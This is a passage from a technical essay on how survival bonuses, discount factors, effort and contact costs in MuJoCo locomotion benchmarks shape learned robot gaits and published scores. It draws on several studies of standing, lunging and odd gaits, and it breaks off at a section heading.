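The simplest way to collect a survival bonus is to stand still. Over a full episode of 1,000 steps this earns 1,000b. A robot that lunges forward at a mean speed v and falls at step T earns T(b + wv), where w is the forward weight. (Both totals ignore control and contact costs.) The lunge earns more when

v > (b/w) × (1,000/T − 1)

The ratio b/w of the survival bonus to the forward-velocity weight is the speed at which a robot earns as much per step from moving forward as from staying upright. It is 1 metre per second on Hopper and 5/1.25 = 4 metres per second on Humanoid.

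Discounting greatly changes the comparison between standing still and lunging. At γ = 0.99, standing still for an episode earns about 100b instead of 1,000b, because the weights 1, 0.99, 0.99², … add up to about 100. A lunge at constant speed v that lasts T steps earns (b + wv)(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which is more than standing still earns when v exceeds roughly (b/w) × γ^T/(1 − γ^T). The table gives this threshold in metres per second.

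| Fall at step | Hopper, undiscounted | Hopper, γ = 0.99 | Humanoid, undiscounted | Humanoid, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 39 | 3.5 | 156 | 14 |
| 50 | 19 | 1.5 | 76 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.58 | 36 | 2.3 |
| 250 | 3 | 0.09 | 12 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.007 | 4 | 0.03 |

A Hopper that lunges at 1 m/s and falls after 100 steps travels 0.8 metres and scores 200 points, while one that never moves scores 1,000. Papers report this undiscounted score, but with discounting the lunge scores higher, at 127 against 100. On Humanoid, a 2 m/s lunge that lasts 100 steps scores lower than standing still both without discounting (750 against 5,000) and with it (476 against 500).

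Discounting can make a lunge score higher than good hopping. A Hopper that moves at 2 m/s for the whole episode earns 3,000 points, or 300 with discounting. One that throws itself forward at 4 m/s and falls after 100 steps earns 500, or 317 with discounting. These speeds are invented for illustration, and a Hopper probably couldn't average 4 m/s from a standing start. Without the survival bonus, the discounted totals would be 200 for hopping and 254 for the lunge. A bonus of 1.5 per step would bring them to 350 and 349, just enough to put hopping first. The bonus makes standing still attractive, but it also counteracts the advantage that discounting gives to early speed.

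### What a fall costs

With discounting and no time limit, a survival bonus is equivalent to a penalty for falling. A robot that collects a bonus of b on each of T steps before it falls earns

b + γb + … + γ^(T−1)b = b/(1 − γ) − γ^T × b/(1 − γ)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is what the robot would lose if it received no bonus and instead had b/(1 − γ) deducted from its reward when it fell. At γ = 0.99, the default bonus is equivalent to a penalty of 100 points for falling on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, and 500 on Humanoid. Raising γ to 0.999 would multiply these penalties by ten. Changing the discount factor therefore also changes how strongly the learner avoids falls, even if the reward formula stays the same.

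The equivalence holds because a fall cuts off all later bonuses. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) removed this condition by training Hopper with a version of SAC, an algorithm that adds a reward for varied actions, in which episodes never end. After a fall, the simulator put the robot back on its foot, and the learner treated the reset as another step in the same run. In most runs, this version earned more reward per step than ordinary SAC, but it scored less than 1,000 points between resets, and a Hopper gets about 1,000 for standing still. Diving is faster than hopping, so the robot could raise its average reward by repeatedly diving and falling, losing the bonus on only one step per fall.

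Farrahi and Mahmood then removed the bonus and subtracted 500 points per fall, and the endless version matched ordinary SAC on the original score. Penalties of 100 on Walker2d and 50 on Ant and Humanoid worked about as well. By the formula above, the default bonuses at a discount of 0.99 correspond to penalties of 100 for Walker2d, 100 for Ant and 500 for Humanoid. The comparison is loose because a robot in an endless run can still collect reward after a fall, but it suggests that quite different penalties can lead to similar scores. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) sets the penalty at 10 points for each of five robots, including HalfCheetah.

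Before version 5, a bug in the benchmark code also gave robots the survival bonus on every step, even when they counted as fallen, according to the Farama Foundation. With early termination switched on, an episode ends at the first step on which the robot counts as fallen, so the error added only one bonus per episode. The Foundation nevertheless reports that robots learned faster once the bonus was limited to upright ones. This may be because episodes are very short early in training, so one extra bonus makes up a noticeable share of the total reward.

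### The Humanoid that stood still

When a policy is nearly motionless, a survival bonus can turn the gradient away from walking. If a robot can already stand for a whole episode, a small change to its policy might make it creep forward at 0.1 m/s but fall in some episodes, on average halfway through. On Hopper, creeping adds 100 points to an episode without a fall, and a fall loses 500 points in bonuses, so the return drops if more than about 18 per cent of episodes end in a fall. On Humanoid, creeping adds 125 points and a fall loses 2,500, so the limit is about 5 per cent. Above these limits, the robot still travels farther than it did when standing, but a learner that follows the return will undo the change and go back to standing.

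Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) ran into this problem in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. Their method tries a small random change to a policy's parameters and the opposite change, then moves the parameters towards whichever gave more reward over a whole episode. The policies were deterministic and linear, so each torque was a weighted sum of the robot's state readings.

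With the default rewards, the search found policies that made the robots stand still for 1,000 steps. Mania and colleagues think these are probably local optima, meaning policies that no small change improves. A motionless Humanoid earned 5,000 points in survival bonuses, minus a small control penalty, and it could earn slightly more by toppling forward at the end. The researchers suspect the designers included the bonus to help policies with random actions, which cannot hold still anyway.

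To solve this, Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for evaluation, so that their scores remained comparable with other papers. The search then found Humanoid policies that averaged over 11,500 points, which they report as the highest in the literature at the time. However, they took most of the rival scores from earlier papers, and changing the training reward changes the problem an algorithm has to solve. Some of their advantage may therefore come from removing the bonus rather than from random search.

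They also criticise the pass marks that researchers used for Humanoid. One earlier paper counted the episodes an algorithm needed to reach 2,500 points, another used 5,280, and Mania and colleagues chose 6,000. These scores translate into speeds if the version they tested had today's forward weight of 1.25 and today's 15-second episode:

| Humanoid score | Points above standing still | Mean speed over a full episode | Distance |
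|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | none | 0 m/s (upright for half the episode) | 0 m |
| 5,280 | 280 | 0.22 m/s | 3.4 m |
| 6,000 | 1,000 | 0.80 m/s | 12 m |
| 11,500 | 6,500 | 5.2 m/s | 78 m |

These speeds are calculated without subtracting any costs. At current settings the control cost cannot exceed 272 points per episode, and a robot that incurred all of it would need to move at 0.44 m/s to reach 5,280 points, which is still a slow shuffle. A Humanoid that stands still earns 95 per cent of 5,280 points and 83 per cent of 6,000.

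A score near 5,000 can also come from a robot that runs and then falls. A Humanoid running at 3 m/s earns 8.75 points per step, so it reaches 5,000 after 571 steps. If it falls at that moment, it has covered almost 26 metres but gets the same score as a robot that never moved. A reader would need the episode length or the distance, not just the average return, to tell the two apart.

A similar complaint came from a contest for programs that made a simulated body with muscles walk. In *Is this reward function good for competition evaluation?*, the GitHub user luckeciano pointed out that the positive part of the reward came from a survival bonus and the duration of footsteps, so an agent could take one long step at the start and hold it. In one test, a single footstep earned 47 points and lost only about 10 to penalties for effort and for deviating from the target velocity. The user later withdrew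 the post's claim that the target velocity was zero at the starting position. The remaining evidence is one user's test, but as with the motionless Humanoid, the penalties for not walking were too small to offset the reward for staying up.

### Bonuses of 0, 1 and 5

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested how a survival bonus affects a two-legged walker in Bullet, another physics simulator. They trained the walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, using the algorithm TD3 and ten runs for each setting. They then tested all the policies without any bonus, so a robot gained nothing merely for standing.

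The default survival bonus of 1 gave clearly the best results. With a bonus of 5, the walker learned to balance but never stepped forward. Without a bonus, it didn't discover a basic gait and got stuck falling forward. Reda and colleagues conclude that some bonus was necessary and that both extremes lead to poor local solutions.

The learner with a bonus of 0 trained on the same reward formula that the test used, yet it did worse than a learner whose reward included an extra term that the test ignored. Training on the formula that best describes a task can therefore produce worse results than training on a less accurate one. This is the main evidence that the survival bonus helps learning in these benchmarks, but it comes from one robot, one algorithm and three widely spaced bonus values, so a bonus of 0.3 or 2 might work better than 1.

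The discount factor probably explains part of why Mania and colleagues had to remove the bonus while Reda and colleagues had to keep it. Mania and colleagues' random search compares undiscounted totals over whole episodes. Even without a bonus, a Hopper that hops at 2 m/s for a whole episode earns 2,000 points, while one that lunges at 4 m/s for 100 steps earns 400. Reda and colleagues' TD3 learner used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives the hopping Hopper 200 points and the lunging one 254, so a bonus was more necessary to stop lunging from scoring higher. The walkers that Duan and colleagues saw jumping forward and falling had also learned with a discount factor of 0.99 and no bonus. However, these studies used different robots, simulators and types of policy, and none of them varied the bonus and the discount factor together.

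The right size of bonus also depends on how the robot is controlled. In another experiment, Reda and colleagues let the policy choose target angles for the joints, and a lower-level controller computed the torques. The policy could then hold a standing pose with one constant set of angles, which made the survival bonus easy to collect. The walker was the robot most prone to standing still, and they avoided the problem by starting its training from more varied poses.

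### Swimmer and the discount factor

Swimmer has no survival bonus and cannot fall, so it shows the effect of discounting on its own. For years, reinforcement learning algorithms scored about 100 on it, and often got stuck near 40. Evolutionary methods, which judge a policy by its whole-episode return, easily passed 300. At 25 points per metre, that is more than 12 metres, compared with about 4 for reinforcement learning. Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues (2022) set out to explain the gap in *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer*.

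The best policies swam like a snake, at a steady speed. Two typical poorer ones began with a burst faster than the snake-like swimmers ever moved, then slowed down. In one, the swimmer threw its tail forward and ended up folded into a U, from which it could not push itself any farther. The reward overvalued this burst because the benchmark measures speed at the "neck" joint instead of at the body's centre of mass.

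At γ = 0.99, the last step of an episode has a weight of about 0.00004 relative to the first. A snake that swims at 0.3 m/s earns 300 points in an episode, or about 30 with discounting. A swimmer that averages 0.48 m/s for the first 100 steps and then stops would score only 48 points, but its discounted total would be slightly over 30. That is higher than the snake's discounted total, and 48 points is close to the score where the algorithms kept getting stuck. As Franceschetti and colleagues put it, the algorithms did find the best behaviour for the objective they had.

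With a discount factor of γ = 0.9999, the last step counts about 90 per cent as much as the first. Four standard algorithms (TRPO, TD3, SAC and TQC) then scored above 300, although two were somewhat unstable. Moving the speed sensor from the neck to the head also works, because throwing the tail forward then barely changes the measured speed.

In this case the standard return ranked the policies sensibly, but the learners learned the wrong behaviour because they trained on a discounted version of it. The forward component alone can therefore mislead learning, since the discounted and undiscounted sums of the same speeds can have gradients that point in different directions. This also affected comparisons between algorithms. Franceschetti and colleagues list about a dozen papers whose Swimmer results they would disregard or treat with care, many of which compare or combine reinforcement learning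 with evolutionary search. Mania and colleagues' table shows the same gap, where random search scores 361 points and PPO about 110.

Raising the discount factor to 0.9999 prevents early bursts in Swimmer, but it could make Humanoid more likely to stand still. A Humanoid that stands still for a full episode collects about 4,760 discounted points at 0.9999, compared with 500 at 0.99, so lunges become less attractive.

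### Survival bonuses hidden in imitation learning

A reward formula can include an unintended survival bonus. In adversarial imitation learning, the robot learns from recordings of an expert, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given movement came from the expert. A common choice is to reward the robot with −log(1 − D), which increases as the movement looks more expert-like. This reward is never negative, so each further step adds to the total. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed how much this bonus matters on Hopper.

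They fixed the discriminator at D = 0.5 for every movement. The reward was then the same on every step and carried no information about the expert, so the robot could earn more only by staying up longer. It learned to score around 1,000 on the standard return, about a third of the expert's level. This beat behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. A Hopper also scores 1,000 by standing through a full episode. Imitation results on Hopper can therefore look respectable even when the robot has imitated nothing, and a fair reading has to use about 1,000 as the baseline.

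The hidden bonus does harm when the task is to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues describe an expert who moves from one state to a second and then to the goal. A learner can instead return from the second state to the first and repeat the opening move, collecting the reward for that move twice. With ideal discriminator values and a discount of 0.99, this detour earns more than the expert's direct route. They saw a similar problem with a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block in as few steps as possible. The arm failed completely with this reward, even with 600 expert recordings.

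The alternative reward log(D) is never positive, and it encourages the opposite mistake. Every step lowers the total reward, so a robot that should stay upright does best by falling early. A third formula allows both signs, but its rewards are mostly negative at first because the discriminator easily recognises a beginner's behaviour, so learners often end the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues address this by learning a reward for the state after the episode has ended. Most methods implicitly set that reward to zero, which can encourage or discourage ending the episode, depending on what the robot could have earned by continuing.

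### Survival terms since 2025

Designers still use survival bonuses and mostly give the same reason. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) includes one to keep the robot from learning to end episodes early at the start of training. *HuMBLE* (2026), on humanoid movement, adds that the constant bonus keeps the total reward positive. This guards against the problem with log(D), since a robot whose penalties exceed its rewards scores highest by falling at once.

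*Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) gives a simulated rat 0.2 points per step for not having fallen, plus two terms, weighted 0.6 and 0.2, for matching a target speed. The paper describes the constant as discouraging early termination without shaping behaviour. A large enough constant did shape behaviour in Reda and colleagues' experiment, but this one is small. If each speed term peaks at 1 before weighting, the constant supplies a fifth of the maximum reward. On Humanoid, at the 0.8 m/s that a score of 6,000 implies, the bonus supplies five sixths of the reward. The rat's speed terms also limit the gain from a fast lunge, because exceeding the target lowers the reward.

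*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a muscle-driven walker trained with a reward of 1 minus an effort cost to one trained for survival alone. The estimated survival probability was 0.691 with the full reward and 0.683 without the effort cost, a difference within the reported uncertainty. The walker trained for survival alone used more muscle effort. In this task, the constant 1 already gave the learner about as much incentive to stay up as it could use.

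Some algorithms add their own survival incentive. SAC rewards varied actions at every step, and a robot stops collecting that reward when its episode ends. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), which includes tests on Hopper, notes that early termination therefore acts as an additional penalty in SAC, and that the penalty grows with the weight on varied actions. Two algorithms trained on the same standard reward can therefore penalise a fall by different amounts.

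Penalties can also become weaker when termination is used to enforce a limit. In one scheme, a robot that violates a limit has its reward for that step multiplied by 1 minus a termination probability. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that this shrinks the penalties along with the rest of the reward. At a termination probability of 0.8, a power penalty of 0.5 lowers the reward by only 0.1. When termination is nearly certain, the robot has almost no reason to save power. The paper's solution is to replace every penalty with a bounded positive reward for the desired behaviour, so that termination always reduces the reward. By the reasoning of Kostrikov and colleagues, an all-positive reward acts as a survival bonus, which suits a robot that has to keep going better than one that has to finish. *When LLM Reward Design Fails*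 (2026) similarly warns that, in rewards written by language models, a bonus repeated on every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending.

Larger networks have not eliminated lunging either. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a Humanoid to reach a target position. In the basic version of the method, the success rate rose from below 40 per cent with 4 layers to 100 per cent with 32. But videos showed the robot throwing itself at the target at full speed and collapsing on arrival, and at every depth it spent almost no time at the goal. The Ant, with four legs to land on, also reached its target at full speed, but it overshot a little and walked back. When the training objective included time spent at the goal, the Humanoid slowed down as it approached and stayed on its feet.

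## What small penalties leave undecided: effort, contact and posture

A robot that stays up for a whole episode gets the full survival bonus however it moves. The standard returns of such robots can differ only because of speed, control cost and contact cost. On most of the benchmark robots, the two costs are so small that the differences come almost entirely from speed, so a strange way of moving can score well if it is fast.

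### How much effort can cost

The control cost has a ceiling because every motor has a largest permitted action. The ceiling equals the number of motors times the square of the largest action times the control weight. For Humanoid, this is 17 × 0.4² × 0.1 = 0.272 points per step. The table lists the ceilings at the version 5 defaults, the speed that would earn the same number of points, and the distance a robot would cover at that speed in a full episode.

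| Robot | Motors | Largest action | Control weight | Highest control cost per step | Speed worth the same | Distance in a full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 2 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.2 mm/s | 8 mm |
| Hopper | 3 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 3 mm/s | 2.4 cm |
| Walker2d | 6 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 6 mm/s | 4.8 cm |
| Humanoid | 17 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.272 | 0.22 m/s | 3.3 m |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 m/s | 30 m |
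| Ant | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 m/s | 200 m |

The last column gives the largest lead in distance that a difference in effort could offset, if both robots last the whole episode. A Hopper that travels 2.5 cm farther than another always scores higher, even if it runs every motor at full torque and the other uses none.

These ceilings assume that the program keeps its actions within the limits. An older version of the Farama Foundation's Humanoid page also mentions a range of −1 to 1, which would raise that robot's ceiling to 1.7, but the page's summary table and the current documentation both give a limit of 0.4.

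On several robots, the whole control cost is smaller than the random variation between training runs. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained each of four algorithms five times per robot. On Hopper, TRPO averaged 2,965 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2,854 to 3,076, and PPO averaged 2,715. Effort could account for at most 3 of the 250 points between them. On HalfCheetah, DDPG averaged 5,037 with an interval from 3,664 to 6,574, which is nearly five times as wide as the 600 points that full torque would cost over an episode. (These scores come from version 1 of the tasks, so the comparison assumes that its control weights matched today's.)

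A fixed maximum penalty also matters less as robots get faster. In the comparison by Mania and colleagues, random search scored 2,345 points on HalfCheetah after a million simulation steps, while SAC scored about 11,500 after ten million. The penalty for full torque would equal 26 per cent of the first score but only 5 per cent of the second.

Ant is the exception. If an untrained Ant picks its actions uniformly at random between −1 and 1, the average squared action is 1/3, and the effort penalty is 8 × 1/3 × 0.5 = 1.33 points per step, more than the survival bonus of 1. Such an Ant would gain more by relaxing its motors than by moving forward at 1 m/s. Trained Ants can also reach the same score in different ways. Mania and colleagues report about 2,500 points for SAC on Ant. If the contact penalty is ignored, a robot could reach that score by walking at 1.5 m/s with almost no effort, or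 by running at 3.5 m/s with half the maximum squared effort.

Even a large control cost depends only on the size of the actions. A motor held at 0.5 gets the same penalty as one that flips between 0.5 and −0.5 on every step, so the cost does not discourage shaking.

Stronger motors can raise the score while making movement less natural. Reda and colleagues describe experiments in which Farzad Abdolhosseini multiplied the default torque limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6 and trained the robots with PPO. Higher limits led to higher returns, but Reda and colleagues warn that they also tend to produce unnatural behaviour. With lower limits, the robots were more likely to get stuck on a poor policy, and below some point they could not walk at all. Reda and colleagues therefore suggest starting with strong motors, so that the robot discovers a gait, and then weakening them during training. The torque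 limit would then restrain effort, which the control cost is too small to do.

### Why a small cost can still affect learning

The ceilings show that effort rarely determines which of two fast policies scores higher, but it can matter more for a slow policy early in training. In *Neuroevolution of Humanoids that Walk Further and Faster with Robust Gaits*, Jackson and Channon trained Humanoid with an evolution strategy, which works much like Mania and colleagues' random search. Many of their robots learned to shuffle, sliding along the floor with small movements of the feet.

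They then cut the control cost to a quarter of its default from step 500 of each episode. At today's weights, this can raise a robot's reward by at most about 0.2 points per step, as much as it would gain by moving 0.16 m/s faster. Yet the median speed and distance in 20 runs with the lower cost were more than twice those in 20 runs with the default reward. In one of the best new gaits, the robot put one leg in front of the other, whereas the robots with the default reward had only alternated their knees.

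A plausible explanation is that the effort penalty matters while the robot is still slow. A shuffle at 0.2 m/s earns 0.25 points per step for speed, about the same size as the penalty for full torque. At that stage, a change that makes the legs swing wider may increase the penalty more than the speed reward, even if it would lead to a much faster gait later. The penalty would then create a mismatched gradient, even though it looks negligible beside a good robot's score.

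The size of the effect is uncertain. Jackson and Channon chose the factor of a quarter after trying several values between 0.2 and 5. They also tested lowering the control cost from the start of each episode and from step 150, but they report a significant gain only when it was lowered from step 500. They suspect that a low control cost early in the episode disrupts the robot's transition from its starting pose to a regular rhythm.

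### The contact cost that disappeared

The Ant and Humanoid rewards are also meant to penalize hard contact with the ground. In 2019, the GitHub user pratikac reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that the last 84 of the 111 numbers describing Ant's state were always zero. Those numbers were the contact forces, which should not all be zero when Ant is standing on the ground. Another user found the same fault in Humanoid with MuJoCo 2.0 and pointed out that the reward therefore differed between MuJoCo 2.0 and earlier versions.

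People had already published results with MuJoCo 2.0, and one user asked whether anyone could still trust them. Another replied that comparing them with results from older simulators was pointless, but that algorithms tested in the same simulator remained comparable. The first user still worried that one algorithm might beat another in MuJoCo 2.0 and lose to it in the older version. Nobody in the discussion posted scores that could settle the question.

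The fault was still present in 2022, when JamesKCS ran ten million steps of random actions in Ant-v2 and every contact reading was zero (*Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*). The Farama Foundation's Ant page recommends older software for reporting version 2 or 3 results with contact forces.

Version 4 dropped the contact forces from Ant's default state. This also removed the contact cost from the default reward, because the code applied it only when a user switched the contact forces on. The maintainers had justified the change by saying robots learned worse when they received the forces as inputs. In December 2022, one of the maintainers conceded that this reasoning was wrong (rodrigodelazcano, 2022). Switching the forces on had also added the contact cost, which lowers the return by itself, so a lower score did not prove that the extra inputs had hurt learning.

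Version 5 always includes the cost on Ant. The Farama Foundation's announcement also lists a fix for a contact cost that had always been 0.

The contact cost has little direct effect on Ant's score. At its limit of 0.039 points per step, it comes to 39 points in a full episode, less than 1 per cent of the 6,000-point pass mark. The missing inputs may have mattered more, since they made up three quarters of the numbers the robot received. One user in the 2019 discussion suspected that the task was harder without them, while the maintainers of version 4 believed it was harder with them. In the announcement's one related measurement, removing inputs that were always zero made training with PPO 5 to 7 per cent faster.

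This limits which published scores can be compared. According to the Farama Foundation, results from versions 2 and 3 can be compared with those from version 4 on the other robots, but not on Ant or the humanoids.

On Humanoid, the contact cost could be much larger if the cap of 10 applies to the cost itself. A single hard impact could then cancel two steps' worth of survival bonus. The penalty for gentle contact would still be small. A robot weighing 400 newtons (an illustrative figure) and standing on one foot would lose about 400² × 0.0000005 = 0.08 points per step. Reaching the cap would take a force of roughly 4,500 newtons, eleven times the robot's weight.

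Jackson and Channon say the impact cost kept their humanoids from hopping. But they do not report training without it, and Mania and colleagues found humanoids that hopped on one leg in the same version of the task. The penalty may discourage hard landings without preventing hopping.

Both bug reports came from users who had looked at the robot's state and noticed the zeros. They would hardly have noticed the problem from an Ant score in the thousands, because the missing component is worth at most 39 points.

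### HalfCheetah on its back

An odd gait can have several causes, which can occur together. The reward formula may reward it more than anything else, the learner may have stopped before finding something better, or the formula may have no component that covers the fault.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) includes a video of a HalfCheetah that moves forward while lying on its back. It was trained with an implementation of Normalized Advantage Function, an algorithm that estimates how good each action is and chooses the best one. Irpan gives no score for the run but guesses at how the robot learned to do this. Through random movements, it first learned that falling forward earned more reward than standing still. It then learned that one burst of force turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more. Once it reliably ended up on its back, wriggling forward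 was easier to learn than getting up and running.

Irpan attributes this to poor exploration. He reserves the term "reward hacking" for clever solutions that earn more reward than the intended behaviour, and considers them the exception. His account fits the scoring rule, since a cheetah that ran well on its feet would probably be faster and so score higher. But the reward doesn't include posture, so getting up would raise the score only if it made the robot faster.

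The cartwheeling HalfCheetah from 2021 differs because it outscored the earlier runners. A better search of the same reward led to a stranger gait. A learner that got off its back and kept improving might therefore end up cartwheeling instead of running as the designers wanted.

### Humanoids that hop, swirl or walk backwards

Mania and colleagues trained Humanoid from 100 random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. They used the random search with linear policies that had first produced motionless robots, but removed the survival bonus during training, and got many different gaits. Some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. These gaits appeared on the seeds where training was slow.

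The paper does not give scores for individual gaits, but Recht (2018), one of its co-authors, published some in a blog post. He shows four gaits that reach 6,000 points and says none of them looks particularly realistic. He says even the best policy, at 11,600 points, has "a very goofy gait" that might not work in reality.

The four gaits at 6,000 points were far from the maximum, since the same method nearly doubled that score in other runs. A better search would probably have replaced them, but it might have found another odd gait, since the policy at 11,600 points was also odd. Recht knew of no higher score at the time. Nobody has shown that this policy was the best possible, but its oddness is hard to blame on a search that stopped too early.

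No reward component covers these faults. Humanoid's only posture rule is that the torso must stay between 1 and 2 metres above the ground. A robot that leans over or holds one leg in the air receives the same survival bonus as an upright one. The forward component depends on how far the body moves in the rewarded direction, so the robot can receive it while facing the other way.

How often researchers notice such gaits depends on how many runs they watch. Recht reports that training was slow on almost a quarter of the seeds, and that these runs found the peculiar gaits. If each seed has a one in four chance of producing a peculiar gait, a researcher who trains with three seeds has a 42 per cent chance of seeing none. Mania and colleagues report that training with three seeds was common at the time.

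Jackson and Channon tried to improve posture directly by ending the episode if the torso's centre of mass moved outside a circle around the midpoint between the feet. With the radius set to three quarters of the distance from the midpoint to either foot, the median speed and distance again more than doubled. The rule made the robots balance better but didn't make them walk like people. In the most striking gait from these runs, the robot dragged itself forward on one leg and pumped an arm for momentum.

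These cases predate 2020, but more recent training methods can still produce similar behaviour. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Humanoid threw itself at its target and collapsed on arrival.

### A Swimmer that passed without swimming

Henderson and colleagues found a Swimmer that curled up and flailed, yet still earned about 130 points. In their tests on Swimmer, TRPO averaged 214 points, PPO 107, ACKTR (another policy gradient method) 50 and DDPG 31, so 130 was above the average for three of the four algorithms. They warn that a rising learning curve can make such a run look successful, and recommend publishing videos of the learned policies along with the returns.

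The flailing robot would also have met one of the published pass marks. In one table, Mania and colleagues compare how many simulation steps different algorithms needed to reach 128.25 points on Swimmer, which the robot would exceed. Another table in the same paper uses a threshold of 325, which it would miss by a wide margin.

Here the standard return favours the better behaviour. The snake-like swimmers that Franceschetti and colleagues studied earned more than 300 points, so the flailing robot was far from the maximum. Discounting probably held the learner back. The reward doesn't need a new component for graceful swimming, because distance already separates the two behaviours. It would be a mistake to treat 130 points as evidence of swimming just because the curve had risen and levelled off.

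### Starting positions the score does not test

A robot can also score high even if it works only from one starting pose, because each episode in the standard tasks begins in almost the same position. Reda and colleagues tested how much this matters, again with TD3 and the Bullet simulator.

By default, these robots start with each joint angle chosen at random between −0.1 and 0.1. Reda and colleagues widened this range to a fraction of the joint's full range of movement. They trained some robots only from the default starts and others from the wider starts, then tested both groups from the wider starts. All scores are averages over ten runs.

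| Robot | Default training and test | Width of the new starts (fraction of joint range) | Trained on default starts | Trained on the wider starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 2,459 | 0.3 | 644 | 2,359 |
| Walker2D | 2,459 | 0.5 | 199 | 1,793 |
| Walker2D | 2,459 | 1 | 10 | 585 |
| Hopper | 2,300 | 0.3 | 761 | 1,358 |
| Ant | 3,422 | 1 | 1,647 | 3,139 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,808 | 1 | 2,118 | 2,002 |

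In the first row, a Walker2D trained from the default starts lost about three quarters of its score when the joints began at angles of up to 30 per cent of their limits. A robot trained on these new starts scored 2,359, close to the default result, so the starts were not much harder in themselves, and the first robot had not learned how to handle them. At the full joint range, both robots did badly, and some of those starting poses may be impossible to recover from.

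HalfCheetah hardly depended on its training starts and did slightly better with the default ones. Reda and colleagues think HalfCheetah and Ant are less sensitive because they are stable after falling to the ground, so they quickly settle into similar positions wherever they start. Ant still lost about half its score, which suggests that stability is only part of the explanation.

The table in the paper lists Hopper scores that match to the second decimal for half the joint range and the full range, which may be a copying error. It also doesn't show how robots trained from wide starts perform from the default ones, so it's unclear how much performance is lost in gaining the extra robustness. Reda and colleagues report that wider starts generally slowed learning and lowered the final return. A researcher who trains and tests under the same conditions would then get a better score from the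 default starts, but a less robust robot.

Earlier work had suggested that the standard test is not very demanding. In 2017, Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues trained linear policies that could complete these benchmarks. After getting similar results with random search, Recht concluded that the tasks are easy and that conferences should stop judging papers by small gains on them. He also doubted that the gaits would work on real robots, because MuJoCo smooths contact forces to keep the simulation fast. Changing the reward weights would not remove this limitation, because the smoothing is part of the simulator.

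### Gaits that differ only under noise

Jackson and Channon provide another example of robustness that the usual test misses. They trained robots with both of their changes, the lower control cost and the stricter balance rule, and compared them with robots trained with only one. Without noise, they found no significant difference in speed or distance. The robots with both changes did slightly better on each measure, and more runs might have confirmed a small advantage.

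They then added random noise to the motor commands. With a noise level of 0.4, the robots trained with both changes covered more than twice the median distance of the others and stayed up longer. This is a severe test, because in the current Humanoid a standard deviation of 0.4 equals the largest permitted action. Still, it showed clear differences between groups of robots whose results had been close in the ordinary test.

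The result also makes appearance a less reliable guide to quality. The most robust robots did not have especially natural gaits. Without noise, they either shuffled with their legs wide apart or dragged themselves along on one leg. The robots trained with the lower control cost alone placed one leg in front of the other, and someone choosing from the videos might have preferred them, but they coped no better with medium or high noise than the default robots.

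### If the task was only to move fast

An odd gait is arguably not a failure. Humanoid's documented goal is to walk fast without falling, which doesn't require moving gracefully or like a person, so a robot that swirls along quickly meets most of that goal. The benchmarks also exist mainly to compare algorithms, and a simple rule that everyone can compute suits that purpose better than a judgement about which gaits look odd.

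This reply is strongest for the Humanoid that scored 11,600 points. It moved fast and stayed upright, and the main objection is that its gait looked strange. Recht's doubt that the gait would work on a real robot is more serious, but the benchmark never tested that. People who only want to know which algorithm finds higher returns can reasonably ignore both objections.

The reply is weaker for the other cases. The curled-up Swimmer was slow, so it failed even if speed was the whole task. The humanoids at 6,000 points could also have moved much faster. The HalfCheetah on its back probably could have too, although Irpan gives no score to confirm it. Humanoid's description also uses the word "walk", which is a stricter requirement than the formula, since few people would call hopping on one leg walking.

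A Walker2D policy that fails when started with bent joints is harder to classify. It succeeds if the task is to move fast from the standard pose. But a reader who takes its 2,459 points to mean that it has learned to walk would expect it to cope with a slightly different starting pose, and the standard return doesn't measure that.

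## The experiment that searched for better weights

People chose the benchmark weights by hand, but a computer can also try many sets of weights and keep the one that trains the best robot. Faust, Francis and Mehta, of Google's robotics group, did this for four of the tasks in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (2019), presented at a workshop on automated machine learning. Their experiment tests fairly directly whether learners would do better with the same reward components weighted differently.

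### The claim in the appendix

Faust and colleagues criticise the default weights in one sentence of an appendix. They write that the standard returns are based on rewards that sum several objectives with hand-chosen weights, and that such rewards "may not have the same gradient or maxima as the true value function". A value function gives the return the robot can expect from each state onward. They do not derive their claim in the paper, and none of their experiments measures a gradient or locates a maximum.

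The sentence also doesn't specify which value function is the true one. If it is the one for the intended task, the sentence means that the weights are wrong. But the sentence is about the reward for a single step, so it may mean only that this reward predicts later rewards poorly, which can happen even when the weights are right. For example, a Humanoid that slows down to regain its balance gives up some reward now to earn more later. The rest of the appendix fits this second reading better, because Faust and colleagues argue that weights closer to the value function would lead agents to good decisions earlier in training.

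The claim is only that a mismatch may exist, and the small HalfCheetah and gradient examples above already show that it can. The experiment adds evidence about how much other weights help in practice.

### How the search works

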